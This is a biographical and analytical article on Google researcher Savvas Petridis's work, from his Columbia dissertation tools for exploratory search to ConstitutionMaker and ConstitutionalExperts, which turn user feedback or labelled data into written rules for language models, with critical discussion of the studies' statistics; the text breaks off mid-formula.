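# Savvas Petridis: from Columbia to Google's People + AI Research

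## Training at Columbia and the move to Google

Savvas Petridis is a computer scientist at Google who designs tools for working with generative AI models. He is on the People + AI Research (PAIR) team, which works on how people use and understand AI. Several of his papers there address the problem that people can often tell a model's answer is not what they wanted well before they can say what should change. Before joining Google, he researched search and brainstorming tools for his doctorate at Columbia University in New York.

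His field is human-computer interaction (HCI), the study and design of how people use computer systems. A large language model (LLM) is trained on large amounts of text and produces text in reply to an input. A prompt is the text someone gives a model to tell it what to do. HCI researchers often begin with a formative study, a small study done before they build a tool, to learn what its users need. Once the tool exists, they may run a within-subjects study, in which every participant tries every version being compared. This lets researchers compare each person's results across versions, which helps when a study has only ten or sixteen participants.

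Computer scientists publish much of their work at peer-reviewed conferences, and four come up repeatedly in Petridis's career. CHI, the Conference on Human Factors in Computing Systems, is the big general conference in human-computer interaction. UIST, the Symposium on User Interface Software and Technology, focuses more on new interface techniques and working systems, and IUI, the conference on Intelligent User Interfaces, covers work that combines interfaces and AI. ACL, the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, belongs to the neighbouring field of natural language processing, where papers more often rely on benchmark scores than on user studies.

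### Columbia and the internships

Petridis did both his undergraduate degree and his doctorate at Columbia. In the acknowledgements to his dissertation, *Designing Exploratory Search Systems that Stimulate Memory and Reduce Cognitive Load* (2023), he thanks his advisor, Lydia Chilton, for teaching him to frame research questions and "write a solid CHI introduction". Chilton joined Columbia in 2017 after a postdoc at Stanford. According to Columbia Engineering's *Lydia Chilton*, she researches computational design, including software that helps people construct visual metaphors for advertisements.

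Petridis's entry in dblp, a public bibliography of computer science, begins with a 2016 workshop paper on sending video over WiFi and includes a 2018 paper on automated fact-checking. His work with Chilton started that year. It includes VisiBlends (CHI 2019), a workflow for merging two objects into one symbolic image, and PopBlends (CHI 2023), on using LLMs to blend concepts.

Spotify is the best documented of his internships. *TastePaths* (Petridis, Daskalova et al., 2022) states in a footnote that he did the work as an intern there, and all five of his co-authors were at the company. Online career profiles also list internships at IBM and Adobe. The Adobe internship has some indirect support, because one of his co-authors on a 2021 paper worked at Adobe Research, but the profiles are the only source for the IBM internship.

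### The argument of the dissertation

Information scientists use the term exploratory search for open-ended searching by people who don't yet know what to ask, such as a student getting to know a dense subject or a team comparing products. Someone who wants to know who was in the Beatles, by contrast, needs one answer that a search engine can look up. Exploratory search alternates between information foraging and sensemaking. In information foraging, people use titles, links and snippets, which researchers call "information scent", to judge which sources are worth reading, and then slowly read them. In sensemaking, they fit what they have found into a mental framework, notice a gap in it, and go foraging again.

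Petridis attributes the strain to memory. People spot a useful source because it reminds them of something, but working memory is too small to keep relating each new source to all the earlier ones.

He explains how one idea calls up another using the psychologist John Anderson's theory of spreading activation, which treats memory as a network. Each node holds about a sentence's worth of information, and links join nodes that a person associates with each other. Whatever someone is reading or thinking about activates nodes in working memory. The activation travels along the links into long-term memory, weakening as it goes, and brings related information to mind.

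Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card had already used the theory to predict behaviour in Scatter/Gather, a program for browsing large document collections, which sorts documents into clusters and summarises each cluster with keywords and titles. For each word *i* in a user's query they computed

Aᵢ = Bᵢ + Σⱼ Wⱼ Sᵢⱼ

Here Aᵢ is the activation of the query word and Bᵢ its baseline level. Wⱼ is the baseline level of word *j* in a cluster's summary, and Sᵢⱼ is the strength of association between the two words. Users should choose a cluster more often if its summary sends more activation to the query. The predictions correlated highly with the choices in the usage logs and beat two simpler methods, one based on shared words and the other on how often words occur together.

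Petridis derives three design strategies from this. The designer should lay out the overview as a network of associations, connect it to what the user already knows, and lead the user from abstract ideas to concrete ones, which are easier to remember.

Pirolli and Card showed that association strength predicts which summary people pick, but they did not show that a screen organised like memory will make recall easier. Support for that claim depends on the three systems that Petridis built. Two of the evaluations compare whole tools that differ in several ways at once, so the effect of each strategy can't be isolated. Only the TastePaths evaluation compares versions with and without a single strategy.

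### SymbolFinder

Novice designers often need images for ideas that have no obvious picture, such as "reform" or "control". For *SymbolFinder* (2021), Petridis, Shin and Chilton first watched five novices search Google Images for symbols of "old", "exciting" and "innovation". Searching for "old" brought up mostly old people. To find other symbols, the novices had to think of related words themselves, and they tended to stay close to one idea. One of them, looking for symbols of "exciting", tried "adventure" and then "explore", and got hiking and camping both times.

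SymbolFinder, which the team presented at UIST, supplies the related words from Small World of Words, a dataset built by asking thousands of people for the first three words that a cue brought to mind. The program takes the 60 strongest associations of a concept and adds the five strongest associations of each of those. It then groups strongly linked words using the Louvain clustering algorithm, which usually yields 12 to 20 clusters. For "control", one cluster contains "rule, government, governance" and another "handle, lever, knob".

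The user first skims the clusters and keeps the promising ones. The team made this a separate phase after pilot users spent most of their time on the first few clusters and ignored the rest. In the next phase, the user opens a cluster to see more words, ranked by a combination of strength of association and concreteness. The concreteness scores come from crowd ratings of 40,000 English words and phrases. For example, "regulation" is hard to draw, but it leads to "referee", which is shown with image results.

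Ten students without design training then took part in a within-subjects study. They searched for symbols for three concepts with SymbolFinder and three with Google Images, with ten minutes per concept. Two graduate students in design then removed duplicates and poor symbols. Petridis reports an average of 14.8 unique symbols per concept with SymbolFinder and 9.92 with Google Images, a gain of 49%. On a ten-point scale, mental demand averaged 5.13 with SymbolFinder and 6.8 with Google Images, while effort averaged 4.87 and 7.43. All these differences were statistically significant. The gain in symbols was largest for "simple" (96%). The tool was less useful for "rugged", where the clusters repeatedly showed rocks and mountains.

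SymbolFinder's pictures also come from Google's image search, so the two tools differ mostly in how the user arrives at a search term. However, participants using Google had to copy and paste each image into a slide deck, which Petridis gives as the likely reason they rated its physical demand higher. Because the score was the number of symbols collected in ten minutes, the time spent pasting may well have widened the gap of five symbols, though it probably doesn't explain it.

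In a case study, three students who illustrate a university science publication used the tool in three 90-minute sessions and produced 32 rough prototypes and six finished illustrations. For an article on police reform in New York, they pursued 7 of the 18 clusters for "reform", and about 60% of the symbols they saved came from outside the most obvious cluster. One student went back to Google Images when she wanted a particular kind of picture of scaffolding with an easily removed background.

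### TastePaths

During his Spotify internship, Petridis applied similar techniques to music. He and his colleagues interviewed five professional music curators and watched them explore unfamiliar genres. The curators first looked for artists they already knew, then tried to work out how the genre was divided, and then sampled individual artists' popular tracks.

TastePaths, which appeared at IUI in 2022, takes the same approach. It starts with a genre the user often listens to and picks three "anchor" artists from the user's last 90 days of listening. It builds a graph of 150 artists from these anchors, linking those who share many listeners. The Louvain method splits the graph into clusters, and the program labels each one with the three sub-genres that best distinguish it from the others. Hovering over an artist plays a preview. The team also built a non-personalised version that uses the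 genre's three most popular artists as anchors instead, so the two versions differ only in their use of prior knowledge, the dissertation's second strategy.

Sixteen people used both versions, each on a different favourite genre, with ten minutes to find five new songs by five new artists. Twelve said they preferred the personalised version. Petridis cites this in his dissertation, under the heading "Personalization is Key", as evidence that prior knowledge is "very useful" for exploring an overview.

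The measurements are much weaker than that. Participants rated the personalised version higher for finding artists that matched their interests (6.5 out of 7 against 5.69), and their playlists were longer (7.25 songs against 5.68). Each difference alone would pass the usual threshold of p < 0.05, at p = 0.047 and p = 0.015. But the team ran eight tests on the questionnaire and nine on the usage logs, and with that many tests, some can pass by chance. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.006. No difference on any measure met that threshold. The version built on popular artists scored slightly higher for engagement, learning and understanding.

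The stated preference also calls for some caution. If participants had chosen at random, a split at least as lopsided as twelve to four would still occur about one time in thirteen. They also knew which version drew on their own listening. The graphs varied in shape by person and genre, too. Petridis (2023) notes that people generally liked the more spread-out graphs with more clusters, and the personalised graphs had slightly more clusters on average. So the only experiment that isolates a strategy from the dissertation does not confirm that the strategy helps, though with sixteen participants it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

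The interviews were more productive. People made their best discoveries between clusters or at the edges of the graph, where an artist might combine two styles they already liked. They mostly ignored the highlighted path meant to guide them and asked for more control. Some wanted to remove clusters that bored them or expand the graph from a cluster they had just discovered. One wanted to tell the guide what she disliked so that it would change course. Petridis observes that recommender systems mostly learn from skips and ratings, and he proposes that they accept "more expressive and natural feedback". He pursues much the same idea in his later work on chatbots.

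### AngleKindling

The third system, *AngleKindling* (2023), is the first of the three to use an LLM. Petridis, Diakopoulos and colleagues met weekly for three months with four professional journalists to find out what would make them more productive. They decided to focus on press releases, which reach newsrooms in great numbers and present whatever they announce favourably. A journalist has to find an angle, a framing that could become a story, and the good angles tend to be those the release's writers would rather leave out.

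AngleKindling uses GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. A full press release was too long for the model's input, so the program cuts it into sections and runs four prompts on each, to get the main points, possible controversies, areas to investigate and possible negative outcomes. The first controversy prompt contained only an instruction and mostly produced lines like "The plan will fail." The team then added three worked examples, using angles the journalists had come up with, and the output became more specific and more tentative.

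To help journalists check each suggestion, the program also highlights the five most similar sentences in the press release. It adds a related *New York Times* article from the previous decade as background.

Twelve other journalists, with 5 to 29 years of experience, tried the tool in a within-subjects study. Each had 15 minutes to find story ideas in a press release from the New York mayor's office with AngleKindling, and 15 minutes to do the same for another release with INJECT. INJECT is an earlier tool that retrieves related news articles, groups them by type of angle, and offers general suggestions for using them.

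All twelve participants preferred AngleKindling to INJECT. On a seven-point scale, they rated its helpfulness at 6.17 on average, against 3.92 for INJECT, and its mental demand at 1.83, against 3.42. Both differences were significant. They also said they were more likely to pursue its angles (6.33 against 4.5), but that difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.058).

The interviews suggest this was because INJECT required journalists to read how someone else had covered a similar story and work out whether the approach applied to their own, while AngleKindling did not. One participant had not considered that a zoning plan might make traffic worse until AngleKindling raised the possibility, and immediately began thinking about which city planners to interview.

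The comparison has two limitations. The INJECT in the study was the team's own partial rebuild, with four of the original's six kinds of suggestion and no search function. The results consist of ratings and interviews. The journalists wrote down their story ideas, but the paper includes no scores for them, so it is unclear whether AngleKindling led to better stories or only made the 15-minute session easier.

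Some participants had similar doubts. One said a suggested controversy could be "made by anyone about anything". Another asked why the tool was suggesting that the zoning plan could cause gentrification, an angle that would take her so long to verify. A third worried that reading the suggestions might blind him to angles he would have found on his own. That last worry seems to me the most serious for tools of this sort, since a journalist who thinks less hard about a press release is not obviously better off, and the study could not detect an angle that nobody thought of.

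The link to memory theory has also weakened by this point. SymbolFinder's association network is an actual network built from human word associations, whereas AngleKindling's is a document in sections with suggestions attached, and the LLM makes the associations.

The journalists next wanted to steer the system. One who usually wrote about finance asked to push the angles in that direction. Petridis and colleagues point out that novices find prompts hard to write, and suggest that journalists could jot down their own angles as they read, which the system could use as examples in its prompt. Software would then turn a user's ordinary reactions to a text into instructions for a model.

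### The move to Google

The exact date of Petridis's move to Google is not public. AngleKindling, presented at CHI in April 2023, lists his affiliation as Columbia. His first paper with Michael Terry and Carrie Cai, on a Google tool for designers, appeared at the same conference, so he was working with the Google group by early 2023, perhaps while still finishing his doctorate.

Sources differ on his present title. In July 2026, Google Research's *Savvas Petridis*, a staff page written in the first person, described him as "a research scientist in PAIR". A month earlier, an online profile aggregator listed him as a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory. The aggregator is the only source for "senior", but the 2024 paper on his prototyping tool MobileMaker also gave DeepMind as his affiliation. The two affiliations are compatible, since Lucas Dixon,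 who co-leads PAIR, is also a principal research scientist in DeepMind, according to Google Research's *Lucas Dixon*. Most likely Petridis works in PAIR and PAIR's researchers are at least partly within DeepMind.

Terry and Cai became his main collaborators. dblp lists five conference papers by the three of them between 2023 and 2025, usually with others. One presents ConstitutionMaker, a tool that turns a user's feedback on a chatbot into written rules for the chatbot to follow. He worked with a different group of colleagues on ConstitutionalExperts, a method for learning such rules from labelled data. They published it at ACL, a computational linguistics conference outside HCI.

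## ConstitutionMaker: turning feedback on a chatbot into written rules

Users can often improve a chatbot's next few replies by criticizing one they dislike, but in the chatbots of 2023 these corrections lasted only until the conversation ended. Petridis, Donsbach and colleagues (2023) tried to make them last in *ConstitutionMaker* by turning them into written rules that go into the chatbot's prompt. The team posted the paper in October 2023 and presented it the following March at IUI, whose proceedings list it as Petridis, Wedin and colleagues (2024).

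Users have to work out what was wrong with a reply and write a rule that would prevent it, which is harder than storing the correction, and most people don't get that far. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset of about a million ChatGPT conversations in which under 4% contained any feedback. That feedback was often no more specific than "wrong" or "The flow is not natural".

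### Constitutional AI

In this work, a principle is a rule in ordinary language that a model is told to follow, and a constitution is a set of these principles. Both terms come from Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published in 2022.

Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) summarise the method's two stages in *C3AI*. First, the model critiques its own answers against the principles and rewrites them, and the developers fine-tune it (train it further) on the rewritten answers. Then a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, such as giving away no personal information. Those choices serve as the reward signal in further training, so developers don't need large numbers of human ratings. People still write the principles, and *Living constitutions* (2026) counts it as an advantage that anyone can read, cite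 and argue with them.

AI companies now rely on such documents for their main models. According to *PolicyPad* (Feng, Kuo and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic uses Constitutional AI to align Claude, while OpenAI uses its Model Spec both to guide the people who work on training and as material the model learns from directly.

ConstitutionMaker uses written principles, as Anthropic did, but inserts them into the chatbot's prompt instead of training the model on them. A new rule therefore takes effect at the next reply, and the user can delete it just as quickly. However, the model isn't guaranteed to follow the rules. Petridis and colleagues concede that it may "forget" older principles as the list grows, and suggest that developers could later use the principles to produce fine-tuning data.

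### What people wanted to write

The team began with a one-hour formative study of two designers and six software engineers at a large technology company, all of whom had experience with prompts. They spent 25 minutes writing principles for a chatbot of their choice, using an early version of the tool that didn't help them with the writing.

The chatbots were already good enough that participants had trouble seeing what to improve. When something did bother them, they had to put their reaction into words and then turn it into an instruction, which they were unsure how to phrase. They found that concrete rules saying what the bot should do and when worked better than complaints. For example, someone who disliked that the bot never introduced itself could write a rule that it should do so at the start of the conversation. Participants also wanted to check whether an individual rule had any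 effect.

From this workshop and follow-up sessions, the team collected 79 principles for bots including a chemistry tutor and the game master of a role-playing game. They fall mainly into unconditional principles, which apply to every reply, like "Limit responses to 20 words" or "Act grumpy all the time", and conditional principles, which apply only in certain circumstances, like "Before recommending a restaurant, ask the user for their location".

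The circumstances in which a rule applies vary. A travel bot that must produce an itinerary once it has all the necessary information has to track the whole conversation. A food bot that should suggest a different cuisine from last night's needs only the user's latest message. Other rules depend on what the bot is about to do, such as a rule to use free text instead of bullet points when listing suggestions. Some rules also take several turns to carry out. The game master's author wanted players to meet small obstacles and fail at their first attempt, so the bot has to wait until a later turn to let them succeed.

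Petridis and colleagues compare conditional principles to small pieces of computation. But an ordinary program checks such conditions in code, while these principles are fragile because the language model has to judge at every turn whether each rule's condition holds.

### From a reaction to a rule

The user first names the chatbot and describes its purpose. ConstitutionMaker then builds a prompt from that description, the current principles and the conversation so far. If the conversation is too long for the model's input, the program drops the oldest turns. At each turn it shows the user three candidate replies, so that someone who would have accepted a passable answer can see a better one next to it.

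The user can respond to any of the three in one of these ways:

- **Kudos** is praise. The model suggests three reasons why the reply is good, and the user picks one or writes their own.
- **Critique** works the same way with reasons why the reply is bad. Once the new principle is in place, the program also generates a fresh set of replies.
- **Rewrite** lets the user edit the reply directly. The model first describes how the two versions differ and then derives a principle from the difference. The team found that this intermediate step produced principles that captured the edit better.

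For kudos and critique, a second prompt turns the chosen reason into a principle. The prompt contains a few worked examples and the conversation history, which helps the model write a rule that says when it applies. The principle then appears in a list that the user can edit. To test it, the user rewinds the conversation to an earlier point, which deletes the later messages and produces new replies under the new rules.

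One participant in the later user study was working on a holiday-planning bot. When she told it she was planning a week in Japan, it immediately produced a seven-day itinerary. She chose critique and complained that the itinerary ignored what the traveller might enjoy. The model turned this into a principle that when a user mentions a location, the bot should ask what they are interested in before providing an itinerary.

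Her complaint described a fault in one reply but didn't suggest a remedy. The bot could have guessed her interests, or offered three itineraries for different tastes. The principle the model generated told the bot to ask about her interests, and specified when to ask. She was happy with the result and said the tool put things into words "a little bit better than I could". Another participant thought the generated principles got him about halfway, which was still easier than starting from an empty box.

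### The user study

Fourteen professionals at a large technology company, including designers, engineers and data scientists, took part in a within-subjects study. All had written at least a few prompts. Each spent 20 minutes with ConstitutionMaker and 20 minutes with a baseline version, writing principles for VacationBot with one and FoodBot with the other. The baseline showed one reply at a time, and participants had to write every principle themselves, though they could still rewind the conversation. The team varied which tool came first and which bot went with each tool.

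Twelve of the fourteen participants preferred ConstitutionMaker to the baseline. On a seven-point scale, they rated it higher on average for helping them write rules that effectively guide the bot (5.79 against 4.0), convert their feedback into rules easily (5.86 against 3.93) and work efficiently (5.86 against 3.64). They also rated it less mentally demanding (3.0 against 5.21). All four differences remained significant after a Bonferroni correction. Ratings on the fifth question, whether the tool helped them think of more diverse rules, did not differ significantly.

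Participants wrote an average of 6.78 principles per chatbot with ConstitutionMaker and 4.42 with the baseline. The 95 principles from the ConstitutionMaker sessions came about as follows:

| Route | Principles | User picked a suggested reason | User wrote the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kudos | 40 | 37 | 3 |
| Critique | 28 | 8 | 20 |
| Rewrite | 13 | – | – |
| Written by hand | 14 | – | – |

Most people scanned the three replies, found their favourite, and gave it kudos if it had a quality their rules didn't yet cover. They used critique when they disliked all three. With the baseline, they mostly wrote rules to stop bad behaviour. One participant said that if the bot was already doing the right thing, "it doesn't need a rule from me".

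That remark fairly challenges the use of the number of principles as a measure of success. Praise can make a good behavior more reliable if the model shows it only some of the time. One woman had told VacationBot about her two young children, and when later asked about hikes, the bot said which were suitable for them in only one of its three replies. She gave that reply kudos and got a rule about using what the user had already said. But praise can also produce a rule for something the bot would have done anyway. The team had encouraged everyone to write at least ten principles per bot, while asking them to include only useful ones, and a tool that produces a principle in two clicks clearly makes it easier to reach ten.

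A longer list of principles isn't necessarily better, either. Kyrychenko and colleagues cut a constitution from 58 principles to 15, and a model trained on the shorter version still performed well on safety benchmarks.

The comparison also can't show which part of ConstitutionMaker helped. The baseline lacked both the three replies and the feedback features, so either could account for the higher ratings. The woman with the two children used the baseline second and said that with only one reply she sometimes didn't know what she was missing. Her experience suggests that much of the benefit came from seeing alternatives, which a designer could add to any chatbot without generating principles. Testing a third version, with three replies but no feedback features, would have helped separate the two effects.

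It is also unclear from the table whose principles these are, because in 45 of the 95 cases the user picked a reason that the model had written. Participants nearly always accepted the model's account of what they liked but usually had to explain their dislikes themselves. One man who disliked a reply about pizzerias couldn't say why until he read the suggestions, which gave him "at least one of many potential reasons". He picked the complaint that the bot had said nothing about the other pizzerias he had asked about. Under the resulting rule, when a user asks about an attribute of the items in a list, the bot should cover every item that has it. The suggestions were useful, but he may have settled for the first plausible reason he saw.

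### Whether the chatbot obeys

The study's main gap is that it did not measure whether the chatbots followed the principles. Participants who rewound a conversation thought the bot followed ConstitutionMaker's principles better, but the study reports only participants' impressions and counts of what they wrote. The team could have tested each finished constitution in new conversations and asked outsiders to score the replies.

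Later studies of other systems give reason to doubt that chatbots will automatically follow written rules. *Roleplay-doh* (2024) describes a tool that experienced counsellors use to create simulated patients for trainees to practise on. The counsellors comment on the patient's replies, and the tool turns their comments into principles. In 20% of responses, the GPT-4 simulation struggled with principles that had several parts or misapplied principles meant only for particular contexts. Such principles are very similar to the specific, conditional rules that ConstitutionMaker tries to produce.

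Models can fail to follow short lists of rules too. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro followed a limit on characters per line 99% of the time when that was its only instruction, but 20% of the time when it had five others. Claude 3.5 fell from 97% to 2%. ConstitutionMaker's users ended up with about seven rules per bot. But the drop is probably much smaller for ordinary conversational rules, because language models are poor at counting characters and a chatbot rarely has to apply all its conditional principles in the same reply.

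Newer models still have this problem when given many rules. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, between 10 and 160 rules at once. With 80 rules, no model produced a single reply that followed them all.

Kyrychenko and colleagues had a small model choose between pairs of replies according to one principle at a time. Its choices matched people's preferences better when the principle was worded positively ("most reliable") than negatively ("least unreliable"). Yet models fine-tuned on a constitution were better at following the negatively worded principles. This finding concerns trained models rather than prompts, but it suggests that a model may not follow a rule just because people find it natural.

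### Rules that went wrong

Petridis and colleagues report that people using the baseline often wrote rules that were too vague. One person told FoodBot to "Be cognizant of the user's dietary preferences" when he wanted it to ask about preferences and allergies before planning any meals. Rules like that often had no visible effect.

Positive feedback in ConstitutionMaker occasionally made a chatbot worse. VacationBot was asking one participant sensible questions to narrow down his options, without any rule telling it to. He liked this and picked a kudos for asking about his budget. The resulting rule told the bot to ask users their budget before offering vacation options, and from then on it asked only about budget. The paper describes such cases as rare, but they follow from the design, because the tool turns feedback on a single reply into a general rule.

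Principles also contradicted each other in both versions. A participant using the baseline asked VacationBot for dog-friendly hotels, got three, and wrote a rule requiring at least ten recommendations. Later he wanted a decisive answer and wrote another rule requiring just one. The bot alternated between the two rules. Each was reasonable when he wrote it, but he hadn't specified when each should apply.

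For vague or over-specific rules, the team proposes that a model ask the user clarifying questions or show snippets of conversation that follow or break the rule. For contradictions, a model could compare rules in pairs and suggest a fix, or the tool could diagram how the rules make a conversation branch. The team also suggests simulated users, such as a parent planning a family trip, who would talk to the bot for several turns so that its designer could judge whole conversations. One participant had asked for something similar because he found it hard to keep switching between playing the user and designing the bot.

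PAIR has since addressed contradictions in *Model Alignment*, an open-source Python library that implements a version of the method. New feedback can add a principle, update a related one or delete one that it contradicts. That would stop the alternating, but in the hotel case the request for one recommendation might erase the request for ten, when he needed to keep both and specify when each applied.

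*Semantic Commit* (Vaithilingam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) leaves more of that decision to the user. Its interface checks a new instruction against an existing list, such as the rules for a coding assistant, and highlights possible conflicts. In early trials, people regarded a missed conflict as catastrophic and a false alarm as a minor nuisance, so the team tuned the system to flag too much. Twelve people then compared it with ChatGPT Canvas, an editor that revises documents more automatically. Half of them chose to see all the conflicts before changing anything, although one button would have made the changes for them. The participants did not report a significantly higher workload than with Canvas, which suggests people will accept some extra reviewing in return for control.

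Some preferences were hard to express as written rules. One participant found it odd to describe the length of a reply in words and would have preferred a slider. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) independently built a similar tool, described in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*. Their system turns phrases in a prompt into controls, so that "funny" becomes a slider and "3 paragraphs" becomes a counter. It then adjusts the probabilities of the model's next words to match the settings. In a twelve-person study, participants came closer to a target style with the controls than with written prompts alone.

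### Later ways of drawing rules out of people

PolicyPad is the closest follow-up from outside Google. Feng and colleagues credit ConstitutionMaker as one of two inspirations for a feature in which a group edits a chatbot's reply and a model suggests a rule that would have produced the edited version. They had first watched nine mental health experts draft rules for OpenAI over 15 weeks. The experts had no model to test their rules on, and one pointed out that a rule that sounds good "may have an unanticipated consequence you don't realize". ConstitutionMaker's rewinding addresses the same need to test rules on a model.

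The team then tested PolicyPad with 22 experts in mental health and law, who worked in small groups. They accepted every rule the system suggested, but that doesn't necessarily mean the suggestions were good. One expert said she accepted some that weren't quite right because they gave her group other ideas. Of the rules written with PolicyPad, 52% contained something new compared with published documents such as the Model Spec, versus 18% of those written with a simpler editor. Experts who rated another group's rules saw no significant difference in quality between rules written with the two tools. PolicyPad also had shared scenarios and a checklist of what makes a good rule, so the suggestions may have contributed little to the gain in novelty.

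Google's Vertex AI Studio dropped the list of principles. Its "refine prompt" feature sends the user's feedback straight to a model, which drafts a new prompt for the user to accept or reject, according to Google's developer guide *model alignment*. PAIR notes that this takes one model call per piece of feedback instead of two, but produces no list of principles that people can consult or reuse in another prompt.

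To help people give better feedback, Sharma and colleagues added six kinds of assistance to a chat interface. In a study of 20 people, participants gave more and better feedback with this interface than with ordinary ChatGPT. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (2026) uses a model to extract rules from complaints users have already made in past conversations, without requiring anything extra from them.

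People may not want full automation, however. *Botender* (2025) describes a system that online communities use to design a shared bot, and some of its users asked for more help turning their reactions into changes to the prompt. The paper recommends suggesting revisions that members can adopt, change or ignore, because earlier studies found that communities often prefer to keep control of the AI systems they use.

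## ConstitutionalExperts: learning written rules from labelled data

ConstitutionMaker needs a person to read a chatbot's replies and react to them. For many tasks, people have already recorded their judgments as labels, for example by marking comments as hateful or harmless. *Constitutional Experts*, a short paper at ACL 2024, describes an algorithm that learns principles from labels alone. Petridis, Ben Wedin and Ann Yuan are its equal first authors.

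Labels also make the results easier to check, because a predicted label either matches the annotators' label or doesn't, while a chatbot's reply can be good in many ways. The team could therefore measure whether the written rules improved a model's output, which the ConstitutionMaker study had not done.

### How the algorithm works

Researchers were already automating the trial and error of writing prompts. ProTeGi (2023) has a model criticise a prompt based on the mistakes it produces, then rewrite it to address the criticism. PromptBreeder (2023) uses a genetic algorithm to evolve both prompts and the instructions for mutating them. Both methods can rewrite the prompt freely. ConstitutionalExperts instead keeps a list of principles for each label and changes one principle at a time.

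It also learns a separate list for each part of the data. In machine learning, a mixture of experts is a system that sends each input to the specialist best suited to it. The specialists here are prompts for the same model. The procedure has seven steps:

1. An embedding model converts each training example into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A clustering algorithm, k-means, then sorts the examples into two or three groups, whichever number separates them better.
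2. For each group, the program starts with three initial sets of principles and has a scoring model use them to label a batch of examples.
3. It samples up to three wrong answers and asks a second model, the optimiser, to explain each mistake.
4. The optimiser proposes two changes per mistake. Each change adds, edits or deletes one principle.
5. The scoring model tries the new candidates on separate validation examples, and the program keeps the best three.
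6. The program repeats steps 2 to 5 for five rounds.
7. To label a new case, it finds the group whose centre is nearest and uses that group's principles.

A change survives if the new list scores well on the validation examples, even if it doesn't fix the mistake that led to it. Keeping three candidates, a technique called beam search, also means that a list with a slightly lower score can still become the best one in a later round.

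The team scored prompts by F1, which combines two measures. For hate speech, precision *P* is the share of flagged comments that really are hateful, and recall *R* is the share of hateful comments that the model flags. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The score runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either measure is low, so a model can't do well by flagging everything or almost nothing.

On ETHOS, a set of YouTube and Reddit comments, the first prompt did little more than define hateful comments as hateful, and scored 0.79. The second version added a principle about threats of violence towards a whole group, with no gain. The third added hate speech aimed at an individual and reached 0.81. The fourth expanded the rule for harmless comments, again with no gain. The fifth replaced the circular rule "The comment is hateful" with one about hatred of a group for characteristics such as race, religion or sex,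 and scored 0.85.

Other learned rules are less sensible. The final prompt for a fact-checking dataset puts "true but misleading" statements under both labels, depending on whether they mislead in their original context or a different one. The sarcasm prompt contains the word "notarcastic". Even so, the rules are easier to read than those from PromptBreeder, whose best prompt for a content moderation task includes the phrase "you will access all your information like an Apple alchemist".

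### What the 10.9% gain consists of

Petridis and colleagues tested the method on six datasets, each with two possible labels. Two come from ParlAI and contain messages people wrote to get past a toxicity filter, either as single comments (Parl-S) or within conversations (Parl-M). The others cover OpenAI's content policies, hate speech (ETHOS), political fact-checking (Liar) and sarcasm in Arabic tweets. The scoring model and the stronger optimiser were both January 2024 versions of PaLM 2, a Google model family that preceded Gemini.

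The table gives F1 scores. "Routing" means using a separate prompt for each group of examples, and the "best rival" is the better of ProTeGi and PromptBreeder. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights.

| Dataset | ConstitutionalExperts with routing | Best rival without routing | Relative gain | ProTeGi with routing | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parl-S | 0.71 | 0.64 | 11% | 0.65 | 0.95 |
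| Parl-M | 0.67 | 0.49 | 37% | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| OpenAI | 0.86 | 0.83 | 4% | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| ETHOS | 0.86 | 0.84 | 2% | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Liar | 0.74 | 0.68 | 9% | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Sarcasm | 0.65 | 0.63 | 3% | 0.74 | 0.61 |

The paper's main result is an average F1 improvement of 10.9% over the best published baseline. That figure is the mean of the six relative gains in the table, and much of it comes from Parl-M. The average gain on the other five datasets is 5.8%. The paper also reports a p-value of 0.016, the lowest a one-sided Wilcoxon test can produce with six datasets. The p-value is that low because ConstitutionalExperts beat the baseline on all six, and it does not measure the size of the typical gain.

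The headline comparison uses routing for ConstitutionalExperts but not for the rival methods. When every method uses routing, the average lead falls to 7.3%, and ProTeGi clearly wins on sarcasm. The 7.3% figure still favors ConstitutionalExperts, because routing made both rivals worse on the Liar dataset. If the comparison uses each rival's better version on each dataset, the lead shrinks to about 4%.

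Routing itself improved ConstitutionalExperts by only 2% on average. One likely reason is that the groups overlapped heavily. The silhouette score, which measures how well clusters separate on a scale from −1 to 1, was below 0.06 for every dataset except sarcasm. The general approach may still produce larger gains. In *One Prompt is not Enough*, Wang, An and colleagues (2024) independently grouped worked examples by similarity and searched for a separate instruction for each group. Their method beat earlier ones in 81% of comparisons on average.

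Petridis and colleagues' method beat LoRA on four of the six datasets, and they suggest that interpretability need not reduce performance. But three of those four wins are by 0.04 or less, while LoRA leads by 0.24 and 0.17 on the ParlAI datasets, whose messages were written to evade a filter. Perhaps people who are trying to get past a filter avoid exactly the features that anyone would think to put in a rule.

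The gains also depended on the scoring model. When the team repeated the tests using the stronger PaLM 2 model for scoring as well, the Parl-S score for a bare prompt with no learned rules rose from 0.50 to 0.76. ConstitutionalExperts with routing scored only slightly higher, at 0.79. ProTeGi outperformed it on hate speech as well as sarcasm. Some of the rules had evidently given the weaker model information that the stronger one already had, so the 2024 scores are a poor guide to how much the method would improve a current model.

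The team lists several limits of the method. All the tasks were binary, and a task without fixed labels would need another way to turn errors into principles. Each change responds to a single mistake, with no record of earlier ones, so a new rule may fit that example too closely or overwrite something useful. The finished list of principles may also contain duplicates or contradictions. The team suggests learning from batches of similar mistakes, having the optimiser tidy the list, and bringing back human feedback, as in ConstitutionMaker.

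### Extracting principles from preferences

Much of the data that developers use to train chatbots consists of annotators' choices between two replies, usually with no reason recorded, rather than labels like "hateful". In *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), presented at ICLR 2025, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues try to recover the reasons by looking for principles that would reproduce those choices. Constitutional AI works in the other direction, using principles to judge replies. Findeis and colleagues contrast their method with Petridis's interactive approach because theirs works on preference data that already exists.

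The aim is to find a constitution *c* of at most *n* principles that maximises

agreement(pₒ, p_M(c))

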